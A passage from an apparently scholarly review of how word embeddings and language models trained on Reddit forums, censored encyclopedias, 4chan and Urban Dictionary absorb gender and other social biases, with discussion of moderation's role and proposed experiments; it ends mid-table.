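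Words in the anatomy clusters were mildly negative on average (−0.120), and words about sexual relationships were close to neutral (−0.035). Words judging women's appearance averaged 0.475, the highest reported for any of the forum's leading labels, presumably because many are compliments. A search for negative language would miss much of what the researchers consider objectifying, since a compliment can still treat a woman mainly as a sexual prospect.

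Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism*, scored words in context. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic sentences, then calculated how often each adjective appeared in one. Their example is "casual", which is neutral in most writing but can appear in The Red Pill in advice to exploit women for casual sex. They multiplied this toxicity rate by the word's gender bias and a measure of its frequency, then averaged the results over all adjectives that leaned towards the same sex. The Red Pill scored among the highest of 14 subreddits for toxicity towards women.

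This makes it more likely that the forum's associations reflect hostility as well as frequent talk about sex. However, the classifier was trained on labelled text from other sources, much of it Wikipedia discussions, and it may classify crude sexual language as toxic even when it isn't contemptuous.

*Finding Social Media Trolls* (2019) describes a separate embedding trained on 1,000 top Red Pill posts as of March 2019. The words closest to "female" were "sexual", "negative" and "sexuality", whereas in an embedding trained on Wikipedia and news text they were words such as "adult", "young" and "woman". This is only weak support for the larger study, because a thousand posts is very little text for training an embedding.

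The standard WEAT lists are less informative about The Red Pill. Only one of the three gender tests, on careers and family, gave a significant result for the forum, whereas the Google News model showed significant bias on all three. On these tests, ordinary news text shows more conventional gender stereotypes than a misogynist forum does. The study reports no WEAT results for Dating Advice, so these tests cannot be used to compare the two forums.

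### Women and men in Dating Advice

The most extreme scores in Dating Advice are lower than those in The Red Pill. The highest-scoring word for women is "floral", at 0.185, and the highest for men is "molest", at 0.174. Each score is slightly below the seventh-highest for the same sex in The Red Pill. Scores from separately trained models may not be on exactly the same scale, and a single top word is a poor summary of a forum, but Ferrer and colleagues report that biases in Dating Advice were weaker across the whole distribution.

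The labels differ more clearly. The five most frequent for women were quantities, geographical names, religion, language and importance, which form no obvious stereotype. Neither anatomy nor sexual relationships appeared in the top ten. The clusters most associated with women included one with "okcupid" and "bumble" and one with only "exotic". The researchers did not consider these clearly negative, though they had doubts about "exotic".

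Their Google News results provide a useful baseline for both forums. The table gives each label's rank for women, followed by its rank for men:

| Label | Google News | The Red Pill | Dating Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and physiology | 5 / 11 | 1 / 25 | outside the top ten for both |
| Intimate and sexual relationships | outside the top ten for both | 2 / 30 | outside the top ten for both |
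| Judgement of appearance | 9 / 29 | 3 / 40 | 6 / 2 |
| Power and organising | 8 / 4 | 61 / 1 | 51 / 3 |

The ranks are only roughly comparable, because the news analysis used far more words and included nouns. Even so, news text associates women with bodies and looks more than it does men. The Red Pill shows this pattern more strongly and adds a focus on sex. Dating Advice lacks the focus on sex and anatomy, but it associates power with men almost as disproportionately as The Red Pill does. On Dating Advice, appearance is also among the ten most frequent labels for women, although it ranks higher for men.

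Much of the language associated with men in Dating Advice is unflattering. One cluster contains "irresponsible" and "unreliable", and one of the most strongly associated clusters contains "pathetic", "stupid", "pedantic", "sanctimonious", "gross", "weak", "nonsensical" and "foolish". The clusters with the most negative sentiment include "abusive" by itself, "miserable" with "depressed", and a group of "narcissistic", "misogynistic", "egotistical" and "arrogant". Words that judge things as good or bad are the most frequent type for men, with an average sentiment of −0.165. In The Red Pill, the same type averages +0.157 for men.

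Ferrer and colleagues conclude that Dating Advice "seems slightly biased towards men", meaning that certain words are more closely associated with men than with women. These words may be compliments, insults or neither, but the phrase could be misread as saying that the forum favours men. VentureBeat's *Researchers quantify bias in Reddit content sometimes used to train AI* avoided that misreading by reporting a "negative bias toward men", although this could suggest that members dislike men, which the study did not establish.

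People often write to an advice forum because something has gone wrong. If many posts describe a boyfriend who lies or shouts, "unreliable" and "abusive" will move closer to "he" and "him", even if nobody in the forum thinks men in general are like that. The word lists make this more likely because they combine pronouns with words such as "man" and "male". Ghafouri and colleagues criticise earlier studies for this, since a complaint about one man then counts the same as a generalisation about all men. They scored pronouns separately from words naming a sex, and found that The Red Pill's toxicity was more extreme towards individual women than towards women as a group. Their 14 subreddits did not include Dating Advice, so it is unclear how much of the negative language there concerns particular men.

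Another possible explanation is that Dating Advice has many female members who complain about men. Lucy and Mendelsohn (2018) give some reason to doubt this in *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities*. When they grouped 400 subreddits by who commented in them, Dating Advice fell into the same group as r/askmen, r/seduction and r/tinder, while all the women's forums they studied fell into another. This suggests that Dating Advice shares more users with men's forums than with women's forums, though it does not show the sex of its members.

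Some of the negative language may come from people objecting to sexism. "Misogynistic", which is usually an accusation, appears in one of the most negative male clusters. Members who criticise a man for his treatment of women would strengthen the word's association with men without breaking the forum's rule. The most strongly associated word, "molest", is also ambiguous, because a warning about a man's behaviour and a joke about it could affect the model in a similar way.

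The paper calls the negative bias against men "significant" but reports no statistical test of it. It also compares only two forums and includes no sample of the Dating Advice posts behind each cluster. The unflattering clusters are good evidence of which words members use more in connection with men, but weak evidence of what members believe about men.

### Checks on the Red Pill model

Embeddings can change when their training text changes slightly, especially if the corpus is small. To test for this, Ferrer and colleagues trained ten more models of The Red Pill, each on a random half of the comments. On average, the most frequent labels differed in rank between women and men by about as much as before. Each half contained about 75 million words, slightly fewer than Dating Advice, so the smaller size of the Dating Advice corpus is unlikely to explain its lack of sexual and anatomical labels.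 The researchers did not report how the highest bias scores changed in the smaller models, so size could still account for some of the difference in those scores.

They also varied the minimum number of times a word had to occur. Raising it from 10 to 100 reduced the number of adjectives from 3,329 to 1,540, and raising it to 1,000 left 548. With the minimum at 100, "tactician", "bombastic", "leary" and "gurian" would drop out of the list for men. At 1,000, none of the seven top male words would remain, though five of the seven female words would.

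The labels changed much less than the words. With a minimum of 100, 19 of the 20 leading labels stayed associated with the same sex, and the other ranked equally for both. With a minimum of 1,000, only 13 of the labels remained, and 11 of those kept the same pattern. The association of men with power therefore probably does not depend on a few rare words such as "tactician".

Changing the number of clusters had a larger effect. Different settings shared an average of seven of their ten most frequent labels for each sex. At every setting, the top ten included anatomy, sexual relationships and appearance for women, and power for men. These themes are more reliable than the labels lower down the list, some of which appear only at some settings.

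The researchers ran all of these checks on The Red Pill only. They did not retrain the Dating Advice model on half its comments, vary its number of clusters or test how well the software identified its adjectives. Small changes in method might not reverse a result as striking as the absence of sexual labels for women in Dating Advice. But with only 30 clusters per sex, such changes could easily alter the order of labels such as quantities and geographical names.

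### What the follow-up changed

The same four researchers revised the method in a second paper, *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020). They criticise their earlier work for ignoring word frequency, choosing cut-offs by hand, and reducing a community's language to general labels. They also write that they had not considered stability, although the first paper's appendix contains the half-sample test.

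The main change is a measure called salience, which combines bias with frequency. If R(w) is a word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most common word, and |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary, then

salience(w) = (1 − (R(w) − 1) / (|V| − 1)) × (bias of w / highest bias of any word)

The first factor is close to 1 for common words and close to 0 for rare ones. "Casual" ranks 1,834th of the 59,712 words in The Red Pill, so its factor is about 0.97. "Visionary" ranks 22,815th and has a factor of about 0.62, while "tactician" ranks 38,426th and has a factor of about 0.36. "Casual" therefore scores well above both before the second factor adjusts for the range of biases on each side. The researchers used ranks instead of raw counts because the most common words in any language occur so much more often than the rest that their counts would have overwhelmed the bias scores.

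The new method also includes nouns and verbs. It keeps any word whose salience is at least four standard deviations above the average, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for each forum. It tries many numbers of clusters and selects the one that best separates them. It then applies WEAT to each cluster and discards those without a significant association. Every Red Pill cluster passed, unsurprisingly, because the method had already selected the words for their association with one sex.

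The new method selected 216 words for women and 194 for men from The Red Pill. These formed 93 and 102 clusters, respectively. Intimate and sexual relationships accounted for 26.3% of the clusters for women, clothes and appearance for 12.3%, and objects for 7%. For men, personal names accounted for 33%, power for 15.8%, violence and crime for 14%, and warfare for 10.5%. Including nouns brought out more of the forum's own vocabulary, such as "plate", which members use for someone they see only for sex. The clusters for men included "leader", "genius", "killing" and "beat".

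The personal names are an example of how labels can mislead. "Trump" and "Obama" fell into the same cluster for men, which the researchers interpreted as a group of role models associated with leadership. But presidents' names would be closer to "he" than to "she" in almost any political discussion, whether or not the writer admired them.

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues repeated the half-sample test with four new models. They compared the sets of common labels using the overlap coefficient, the number of labels two sets share divided by the size of the smaller set. For each sex, the average overlap with the original model was 0.83. In every model, the sets for women and men overlapped little. Among the training settings they varied, reducing the vectors from 200 numbers to 100 changed the results most, but the differences between women and men remained clear.

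The researchers still recommend interpreting the results with knowledge of the forum. For example, the cluster containing "casual" had positive sentiment, but they link it to members' ambition to have casual relationships with as many women as possible. They applied the revised method to The Red Pill and a forum for atheists, but not to Dating Advice. Their comparison of the two dating forums therefore relies on the earlier method, which used hand-picked cut-offs and did not adjust for rare words.

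## How far moderation explains the difference between the two forums

Dating Advice's rule against sexist remarks probably explains only a small part of why its model lacks The Red Pill's sexual associations with women. The forums also had different purposes, members and beliefs. Ferrer and colleagues compared them without measuring moderation, either by counting removals or by examining removed comments separately. They also acknowledge that, without human interpretation, their method "does not tell us much about why certain biases arise".

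Anyone who credits moderation with the difference has to accept four claims:

1. The forums' moderators enforced different rules about sexist remarks.
2. Those rules changed the text that the forums left behind.
3. The difference in text produced the difference in associations.
4. Nothing else accounts for the gap.

The claim that nothing else accounts for the gap is the weakest, but the evidence for the others is also incomplete.

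### Two forums with rules

The Red Pill also had moderators, who removed posts they considered inappropriate, and a sidebar with links to the forum's norms and rules (Perry and DeDeo, 2021, *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online*). The comparison is therefore between two moderated forums with different norms.

It is unclear how strictly Dating Advice's moderators applied their rule, or when they introduced it. Ferrer and colleagues took the rule from the forum's description, which they presumably read in about 2020, while the comments date from 2011 to 2018. If the moderators added the rule in 2016, it could not have affected what members wrote in the first five years.

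### What the moderators could have removed

Removals can only explain the gap if the removed comments are missing from the corpus, and many may still be in it, because Pushshift often copied comments before moderators acted. The earliest comments are an exception, because Pushshift began collecting Reddit data in 2015 (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020, *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*). By the time it copied Dating Advice's comments from 2011, moderators must have dealt with them years earlier.

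The Pushshift archive seems to hold about half of what moderators remove. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) searched it for comments that moderators had removed from a wide range of subreddits, and recovered about 20,000 but could not find another 21,000. The share for Dating Advice could be quite different. But if its corpus includes most of the removed remarks, the model learned from them anyway, and the rule could have affected the model only by making members more careful or keeping some people away.

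"Fuckable" occurs 1,152 times in The Red Pill. At The Red Pill's rates, the smaller Dating Advice corpus would contain roughly 630 uses of the word, and moderators could plausibly remove that many comments over eight years. It would also contain roughly 3,700 uses of "casual", few of which would break a rule against sexist remarks. Removals might therefore explain why some crude words are absent from Dating Advice, but they don't explain well any difference in how members use ordinary words.

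### Size, vocabulary and rare words

Ferrer and colleagues trained both models in the same way, so differences in the text most likely produced the differences in associations. However, the texts differ in length and vocabulary as well as in what members wrote about women.

The Red Pill's model contains 59,712 words and Dating Advice's only 28,583. The highest score in a larger vocabulary tends to be higher by chance, just as the tallest person in a big crowd tends to be taller than the tallest person in a small one. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of n independent scores is roughly

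σ √(2 ln n)

The formula gives 4.69σ for The Red Pill and 4.53σ for Dating Advice, a difference of about 3.5%. The Red Pill's actual top score is 32% higher than Dating Advice's for women and 52% higher for men, so the number of words alone probably explains little of the gap. However, the formula assumes that every word's score is equally noisy, and the scores of rare words are noisier.

The Red Pill's list also includes relatively rarer words, because the minimum was ten uses for both forums but The Red Pill's text is nearly twice as long. In a corpus the size of Dating Advice's, "Gurian" would appear about nine times instead of 16 and miss the cutoff, while "tactician" would appear about 16 times instead of 29. The Red Pill's highest male scores are therefore hard to compare with anything in Dating Advice, though its leading female words are common enough to avoid this problem.

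Word frequency can also distort scores when there is no association to find. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its context. No word in the shuffled text should lean towards either sex, but in skip-gram models trained on it, words leaned towards men on average, and more frequent words leaned further. They suspect this happens because male words are more common in Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

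In The Red Pill, where men write mostly about women, "she" may well be more common than "he". The distortion could then push frequent words towards women instead. Ferrer and colleagues do not report how often each forum used these pronouns, so the size and direction of any distortion are unclear.

Corpus size is unlikely to be the main reason for The Red Pill's extreme results. Ghafouri and colleagues drew ten random samples of 100,000 comments from each forum they studied, so The Red Pill's size does not explain its high score for toxicity towards women. However, their study did not include Dating Advice.

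Ferrer and colleagues also seem to have analysed different numbers of adjectives, 300 per sex for The Red Pill and 200 for Dating Advice. A longer list includes more weakly associated words and produces more clusters, so a label's rank of 61st in one forum cannot be compared directly with its rank of 51st in the other. The difference in list length is unlikely to explain why sex and anatomy rank at the top for The Red Pill.

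The sentiment scores for both forums don't account for context, so "abusive" counts as equally negative in "he was abusive" and "he was never abusive". This limitation weakens claims about hostility towards men, but doesn't affect the findings about which subjects each forum associated with women.

### Ideology and self-selection

The Red Pill exists to discuss "sexual strategy", so its members would probably have used sexual words about women under almost any rules that allowed the forum to continue. Its ideology may also explain the association between men and power. Perry and DeDeo analysed about 3.1 million comments from the forum with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and traced how newcomers moved between topics. Self-help subjects such as diet, exercise and addiction attracted people at first. Most soon left, but a smaller group stayed far longer.

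Members who adopted the forum's explanations of the world were more likely to stay, and explanations based on status hierarchies predicted the longest involvement. If these members also wrote a large share of the text, their interest in status could have helped make power the most frequent label for men. Perry and DeDeo did not train embeddings, so this link is only an inference.

People who join a forum may also start to write differently. In *Making a Radical Misogynist*, Habib, Srinivasan and Nithyanand (2022) followed Reddit users over 68 months and measured eight traits in their writing, including toxicity, references to feminism, and words about grievance and power. Traits of language and outlook rose significantly after users took part in a manosphere community even once, compared with a control group. Acceptance by the community, estimated from votes, also had a sharp effect. A control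 group cannot entirely rule out that people join such a forum when their views are already changing. But the results suggest that The Red Pill's language reflects its influence on members as well as the kind of people it attracted.

Moderation can itself cause selection, so the two are not always competing explanations. If someone who wants to insult women avoids Dating Advice because of its rule, the rule has changed the corpus without a moderator removing anything. The text would look much the same if that person stayed away because the forum's advice seemed useless, though the rule would then have had no effect.

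The difference also depends on whom members write about. Dating Advice invites questions about any aspect of dating, so a typical post might describe a particular boyfriend or girlfriend and ask what to do. The Red Pill advises men on how to deal with women. Even if both forums had the same rule and equally strict moderators, the words near "she" and "he" would still differ between them.

### The unflattering words about men

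Dating Advice forbids "any bashing", whoever the target is. The rule does not seem to have made the forum's language about the sexes neutral, because the model associates many unflattering words, including "abusive", "unreliable" and "pathetic", more with men than with women.

One possible explanation is that members were describing bad experiences. A moderator would have no reason to remove "My ex was abusive and I finally left him", but it places "abusive" close to "him". Nobody has tested this explanation on Dating Advice. Moderators may also have tolerated insults about men more than insults about women, or many members may have had a low opinion of men.

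Researchers could distinguish these explanations. If the posts mostly describe individual partners, "abusive" should be much closer to "he" and "him" than to "men". If members often generalise, it should be close to "men" too. If moderators enforced the rules unevenly, the removed comments should include a larger share of the forum's harsh remarks about women than of its equally harsh remarks about men. The published scores cannot settle the question because Ferrer and colleagues combined pronouns and nouns in one list.

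Ghafouri and colleagues found similar language in other forums. The words associated with men included "unemployed" and "unsuccessful" in r/FemaleDatingStrategy, a dating forum for women, and r/TheGirlSurvivalGuide, which offers tips on daily life. The researchers suggest these words may describe the sort of men that members advise each other to avoid. In two feminist forums, men were associated with "arrogant" and "misogynistic", which also appear together in a Dating Advice cluster.

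These scores used words such as "man" and "father" but not pronouns, so the unflattering words in those forums do not come only from sentences about what "he" did. However, a member can also write "this man" to refer to one boyfriend.

### Other forums about gender and relationships

In *Using Platform Signals for Distinguishing Discourses*, LaViolette and Hogan (2019) compared r/MensRights, an anti-feminist forum, with r/MensLib, a pro-feminist one. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (2020) describes men's rights activists as focusing on social issues and institutions that they believe discriminate against men. Both forums discuss suicide, child custody and mental health, and 780 of the 1,000 most common words in their top-rated comments were the same.

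LaViolette and Hogan analysed 677,866 comments from 2016 and 2017. Members of r/MensLib used "masculinity" 7.9 times as often as members of r/MensRights. Among the gender words and pronouns examined, only "she" and "her" were more common in r/MensRights, especially in its top-rated comments. The researchers interpret this as a focus on individual women's actions, whereas r/MensLib members more often discussed the roles society expects of men. Ideology can therefore greatly affect how members of two forums write about the same subject. The study did not measure moderation, so different rules may also have contributed.

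Voting may sharpen the differences between the forums without removing any comments. LaViolette and Hogan trained three kinds of classifier to tell which forum a comment came from. Each was two to three percentage points more accurate on samples that favoured highly rated comments than on random samples.

But opposing views do not always lead to different associations. Ghafouri and colleagues listed the 100 adjectives most characteristic of each forum's language about each sex, considering both bias and frequency, and counted how many each pair of forums shared. r/MGTOW is another misogynist forum, and r/IncelTear ridicules incels, often by quoting them.

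| Forums compared | Shared adjectives for women | Shared adjectives for men |
|---|---|---|
| The Red Pill and r/MGTOW | 33 | 25 |
| The Red Pill and r/IncelTear | 31 | 14 |
| The Red Pill and r/FemaleDatingStrategy | 8 | 4 |
| r/MensRights and r/MensLib | 39 | 28 |

The Red Pill shares almost as many adjectives for women with r/IncelTear as with r/MGTOW. Words such as "promiscuous" and "casual" are associated with women in r/IncelTear too, probably because its members quote misogynist comments to mock them. A forum's associations with women may therefore reflect what its members discuss more than what they believe. If sexual words are missing from Dating Advice's leading labels, members may have had less reason to use them.

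r/FemaleDatingStrategy is a useful warning against treating the absence of Red Pill vocabulary as a sign of respect. It shares only eight adjectives for women with The Red Pill, but it still scored significantly for toxicity towards both men and women.

Neither study shows that stricter forums have weaker gender associations. Ghafouri and colleagues found that toxicity towards women in r/MensRights and r/MensLib did not significantly exceed that in random Reddit comments. They suggest moderation and ideology as possible reasons, but did not test either. They also point out that Reddit has banned several of the high-scoring forums and left these two open. But Reddit bans forums because of what members write, so this pattern does not show that weak moderation caused the toxicity. (They include The Red Pill among the banned forums, with a date of 2018, but Perry and DeDeo collected posts from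 it up to January 2021.)

r/relationship_advice would make a good comparison, since its moderators remove a large share of opening posts, but it was not among the forums in either study. Solska and Sawicki (2024), in *Decoding gender bias through a textual exploration of Reddit /r/MensRights community*, examined sexist language in r/MensRights alone, which gives no basis for comparing different rules.

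### Censorship in two Chinese encyclopedias

Better evidence on content control comes from outside Reddit. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared embeddings of Chinese-language Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a similar encyclopedia run by a Chinese company. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia completely since May 2015, but does not control what its editors write. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On politically sensitive pages, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests of 1989, Baidu Baike returned an error.

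Yang and Roberts used embeddings that another team had trained on each encyclopedia with the same method. They chose ten political categories and predicted which encyclopedia would present each one more favourably. They measured whether words in each category were closer to positive or negative terms, using two sets of terms. One set came from themes in government propaganda, such as stability and chaos, and the other came from a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

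They also took two precautions that Ferrer and colleagues did not. They adjusted each of the 300 numbers in the vectors to have the same average and spread in both models, and they compared only words that appeared in both vocabularies.

In these selected results, a negative effect means that Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable than Wikipedia's:

| Category | Propaganda terms | General terms |
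|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and other denounced figures | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences went in the direction the researchers expected, and a comparison between Wikipedia and the government newspaper *People's Daily* gave broadly similar results. But the choice of terms affected the result for freedom, which had clearly worse associations in Baidu Baike when measured with the propaganda terms and showed no significant difference with the general ones.

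The result for dissidents on the general terms was the opposite of what was predicted. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Two thirds of 18 denounced figures had more pages linking to them in Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, even though Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries. Removing text about someone may leave a model with a weak association instead of a hostile one.

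To find out whether these differences could affect a later system, the researchers trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The most accurate type of classifier scored 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. But the errors followed a pattern. Compared with Wikipedia's embeddings, Baidu Baike's led all three types of classifier to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Communist Party praises more positively.

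One headline reported the Taiwanese leader Tsai Ing-wen's hope that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers considered it positive. A classifier with Wikipedia's embeddings also labelled it positive, but the same classifier with Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled it negative. For headlines about freedom and collective action, the effects were smallest in the most accurate classifier. None of the classifiers showed a significant difference for headlines about surveillance or social control.

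The study is good evidence that two bodies of text written under different controls can produce different associations, and that a later classifier can inherit the difference without becoming less accurate overall. As Yang and Roberts point out, it does not isolate the effect of censorship. Censorship affects who becomes an editor, what they know and what they are willing to write, and the encyclopedias may also differ in other ways. The comparison of the dating forums has much the same problems.

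The encyclopedia results also provide little evidence about how well rules against hate work, and the size of the effect there can't be used to estimate the effect of Dating Advice's rule. Baidu Baike's controls exclude whole subjects, restrict sources and favour official positions. Dating Advice's rule prohibits attacks and sexist remarks, but members can still discuss sex, breakups or the behaviour of men and women.

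### An experiment that would isolate moderation

Researchers could measure the effect of removals by training two sets of models on a single forum. One set would learn from everything members posted and the other only from what moderators left up. The writers, subjects and dates would be the same, so a consistent difference between the sets would have to come from the removals.

Much of the data needed to test the effect of moderation already exists. The Pushshift archive records when a member posted each comment and when the archive copied it, so researchers could choose periods in which it copied comments within minutes and check which ones moderators later removed. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* also provides labels showing which norm each of more than 40,000 removed comments broke. With these labels, researchers could test whether removing misogynistic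 slurs has a different effect from removing other abuse.

To keep the two corpora the same size, the moderated version should contain an extra surviving comment of similar length and date for each removed comment in the full version. Researchers should also make a third version by replacing the same number of surviving comments at random, which would show how much the scores change when the comments differ but moderation plays no part. They should train several models on each version, because random starting values can make the results differ slightly each time.

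The measurements could avoid several problems in the original comparison. Researchers would choose the words to test in advance, compare only those that appear in every model, and score pronouns separately from words such as "women" and "men". They could also check the results with a simpler measure that Valentini and colleagues recommend:

log [P(word | near female terms) / P(word | near male terms)]

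This measure uses direct counts of how often words occur near each other, and in the paper's tests it did not clearly depend on word frequency. It misses the indirect associations that embeddings detect, so it is better as a check on embeddings than as a replacement for them.

Comparing kept and removed comments would still miss anything members decided not to write because they knew the rule, as well as people who never joined. To include these effects, researchers would need to compare equal amounts of text from before and after a forum introduced a rule. They would also need similar forums whose rules stayed the same, to account for changes across Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used such comparison forums when they studied The Red Pill's quarantine, although they counted words rather than training embeddings.

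If the associations changed among members who posted both before and after the rule, those members probably became more careful. If they changed only when the analysis included people who arrived or left, a change in who was posting would be the more likely explanation.

Moderators may introduce a rule because hostile users have just arrived, and the text could then change for reasons unrelated to the rule. In a stronger experiment, researchers would recruit similar forums and randomly choose when each one adopts the same rule. They could then use the forums still waiting for the rule to estimate what happens without it. For Dating Advice itself, researchers could try comparing kept and removed comments in archived data, but for a before-and-after study they would need to find out when its moderators wrote the rule.

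## Models trained on banned, loosely moderated and other online communities

Researchers have trained models on comments from banned subreddits, posts from loosely moderated message boards such as 4chan, and text from more ordinary forums. Models trained on abusive communities tend to produce more abuse, but they don't consistently treat social groups more unequally. On some tests, an embedding trained on Wikipedia is more biased than one trained on 4chan. Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and none separates the effect of moderation from other differences between communities.

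### BERT retrained on banned subreddits

Caselli and colleagues made HateBERT by continuing to train BERT on about 1.48 million comments from subreddits that Reddit had banned for abusive or hateful content, going through the comments 100 times. Members wrote the comments between January 2012 and June 2015, while their communities were still open.

The insults that replaced BERT's original answers to "Women are ___" were also more probable than those answers had been. The original top answer, "excluded", had a probability of 0.075, while the insult that replaced it had 0.188. The top three insults had a combined probability of 39%, about three times that of the original three answers. The probabilities rose perhaps because the model had processed the same comments so many times.

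Yet most of the comments were not openly abusive, and terms from the researchers' list of offensive words made up only 1.2% of the corpus. The probe may have magnified this small share, because its result depends on how often insults follow openings such as "Women are". A forum comment that begins this way is likely to continue with an opinion, so insults could be far more common there than in the corpus as a whole.

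The experiment lacks a control that would show how much of the change came from the abusive communities. The ordinary BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, where "women are" might be followed by "excluded from the priesthood" or "encouraged to apply". HateBERT was retrained on Reddit arguments, which changed the type of writing as well as the amount of abuse in it. A second BERT, retrained for just as long on the same number of comments from well-moderated subreddits, would show the effect of Reddit's informal style alone. If that model also completed "women are" with an insult, but with a probability of 0.05, most of the rise to 0.188 would probably come from the banned communities.

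Even with that control, the result would concern an unusual set of communities. Reddit's administrators banned them for what their members wrote, so the corpus was bound to be abusive. It is also skewed towards r/fatpeoplehate. The researchers acknowledge this problem and later collected about 1.3 million more messages, partly to correct it. They published the probabilities for "women" but not for "men", so readers cannot calculate from the paper whether retraining widened the difference between the sexes.

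Caselli and colleagues made HateBERT to detect abuse, and it does this somewhat better than ordinary BERT. On tweets labelled for abusive language, its F1 score was 0.765, compared with 0.727 for BERT. Text from banned communities can therefore be useful for moderation software, even though it would be poor training data for a chatbot.

### Embeddings from 4chan, Urban Dictionary and Twitter

4chan and 8chan are message boards where anonymous users post with few restrictions. Urban Dictionary is a website where users define slang and vote on each other's definitions. *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks* (Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan, 2022) compares embeddings trained on these sites and on Twitter with embeddings trained on Google News and Wikipedia. The five words closest to "queer" are neutral terms such as "LGBTQ" and "lesbian" in the Google News embedding, but mostly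 slurs in the embedding trained on 4chan and 8chan.

The researchers then measured gender and racial bias in four ways:

- WEAT, described earlier, compares how close two groups are to two lists of words.
- Relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) uses a classifier trained to separate positive words from negative ones. It measures how unevenly the classifier assigns negative sentiment to words for different groups.
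- Relative norm distance (RND) compares how far neutral words, such as occupations, are from the average vector for each group.
- The embedding coherence test (ECT) checks whether a list of words has the same order of closeness to both groups. A higher score means less bias.

The table gives each embedding's gender bias followed by its racial bias. Higher scores mean more bias on every measure except ECT.

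| Training text | WEAT | RNSB | RND | ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.778 / 0.179 | 0.033 / 0.095 | 0.087 / 0.151 | 0.752 / 0.786 |
| Wikipedia | 0.893 / 0.439 | 0.052 / 0.118 | 0.204 / 0.253 | 0.829 / 0.903 |
| Twitter | 0.407 / 0.275 | 0.041 / 0.122 | 0.127 / 0.179 | 0.935 / 0.898 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.346 / 0.093 | 0.031 / 0.132 | 0.051 / 0.196 | 0.652 / 0.726 |
| 4chan and 8chan | 0.699 / 0.271 | 0.059 / 0.299 | 1.666 / 2.572 | 0.783 / 0.835 |

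The 4chan and 8chan embedding has the most gender and racial bias on RNSB and RND, while the Wikipedia embedding has the most of both on WEAT. The Urban Dictionary embedding has the least gender bias on three measures and the most on the fourth. Elsafoury and colleagues therefore call the ranking inconclusive. They suggest that social bias sometimes appears as slurs and profanity, which are common on social media, and sometimes in inoffensive language, which Wikipedia also contains.

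The measures also have problems. The gender tests average over several themes, including family and careers, science and the arts, and positive and negative words, so one score mixes stereotypes with attitudes. RND uses straight-line distance, which depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction. The gender score for 4chan and 8chan is about eight times the next highest, and longer vectors could account for some of the gap.

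The developers of these embeddings also used different training algorithms. The 4chan and 8chan embedding learned to predict a word from its neighbours, the reverse of skip-gram. The Urban Dictionary embedding used fastText, which can also learn from parts of words, and the Wikipedia and Twitter embeddings used GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words appear together. Elsafoury and colleagues acknowledge that training every embedding with one algorithm would show the effect of the text more directly, but they chose to study the released versions because other researchers already use them.

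Wikipedia and Twitter are the fairest comparison in the table because both embeddings used GloVe. The Wikipedia embedding has more gender bias on all four measures. It also has clearly more racial bias on WEAT and RND, with almost no difference on the other two. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that informal, less carefully edited text always produces more biased embeddings. They don't prove that encyclopedia articles are more sexist than tweets, because the two corpora also differ in size and subject.

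Kulkarni and Wang (2017) found a similar mixture in an earlier study of Urban Dictionary, *TFW, DamnGina, Juvie, and Hotsie-Totsie*. They trained an embedding on the example sentences that users supply with their definitions. Occupations leaned towards one sex only slightly more strongly in this embedding (0.09) than in a Google News embedding (0.08). However, people's names were closer to sexual insults in the slang embedding than in the news one, and women's names were closer than men's in both.

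Kulkarni and Wang also report stronger religious prejudice in slang, with an average score of 0.34 compared with 0.16 for Google News. This comparison is less convincing because each score is the average closeness of religious terms to a list that includes "good" and "suave" as well as "terrorist" and "evil". A higher average could mean that religious terms are closer to compliments as well as insults, or that all words are closer together in the slang embedding. Better evidence of prejudice comes from within the slang embedding, where "Islam" and "Muslim" were among the religious terms closest to "terrorist" and furthest from "good".

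Many first names also have their own Urban Dictionary entries. "Debby", for example, is defined as a woman whom men look at. Tests that use names to represent social groups, such as the racial tests by Elsafoury and colleagues, may therefore partly measure what users think of particular names.

### How closely profanity is tied to each group

Standard bias tests mostly measure stereotypes, such as a link between women and family. *SOS* (Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of a different bias, called systematic offensive stereotyping. It measures how closely an embedding associates swear words with inoffensive names for a group.

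They averaged the vectors of 279 swear words and calculated the cosine similarity between that average and each of a list of words such as "woman", "wife", "lesbian" and "Mexican". They then rescaled the results for each embedding:

score(w) = (cosine of w − lowest cosine) / (highest cosine − lowest cosine)

The group word closest to profanity therefore gets 1, and the furthest gets 0. These are the average scores for five of the 15 embeddings they tested. (The Twitter embedding did not contain the words for straight people.)

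| Training text | Women | Men | LGBTQ | Straight | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
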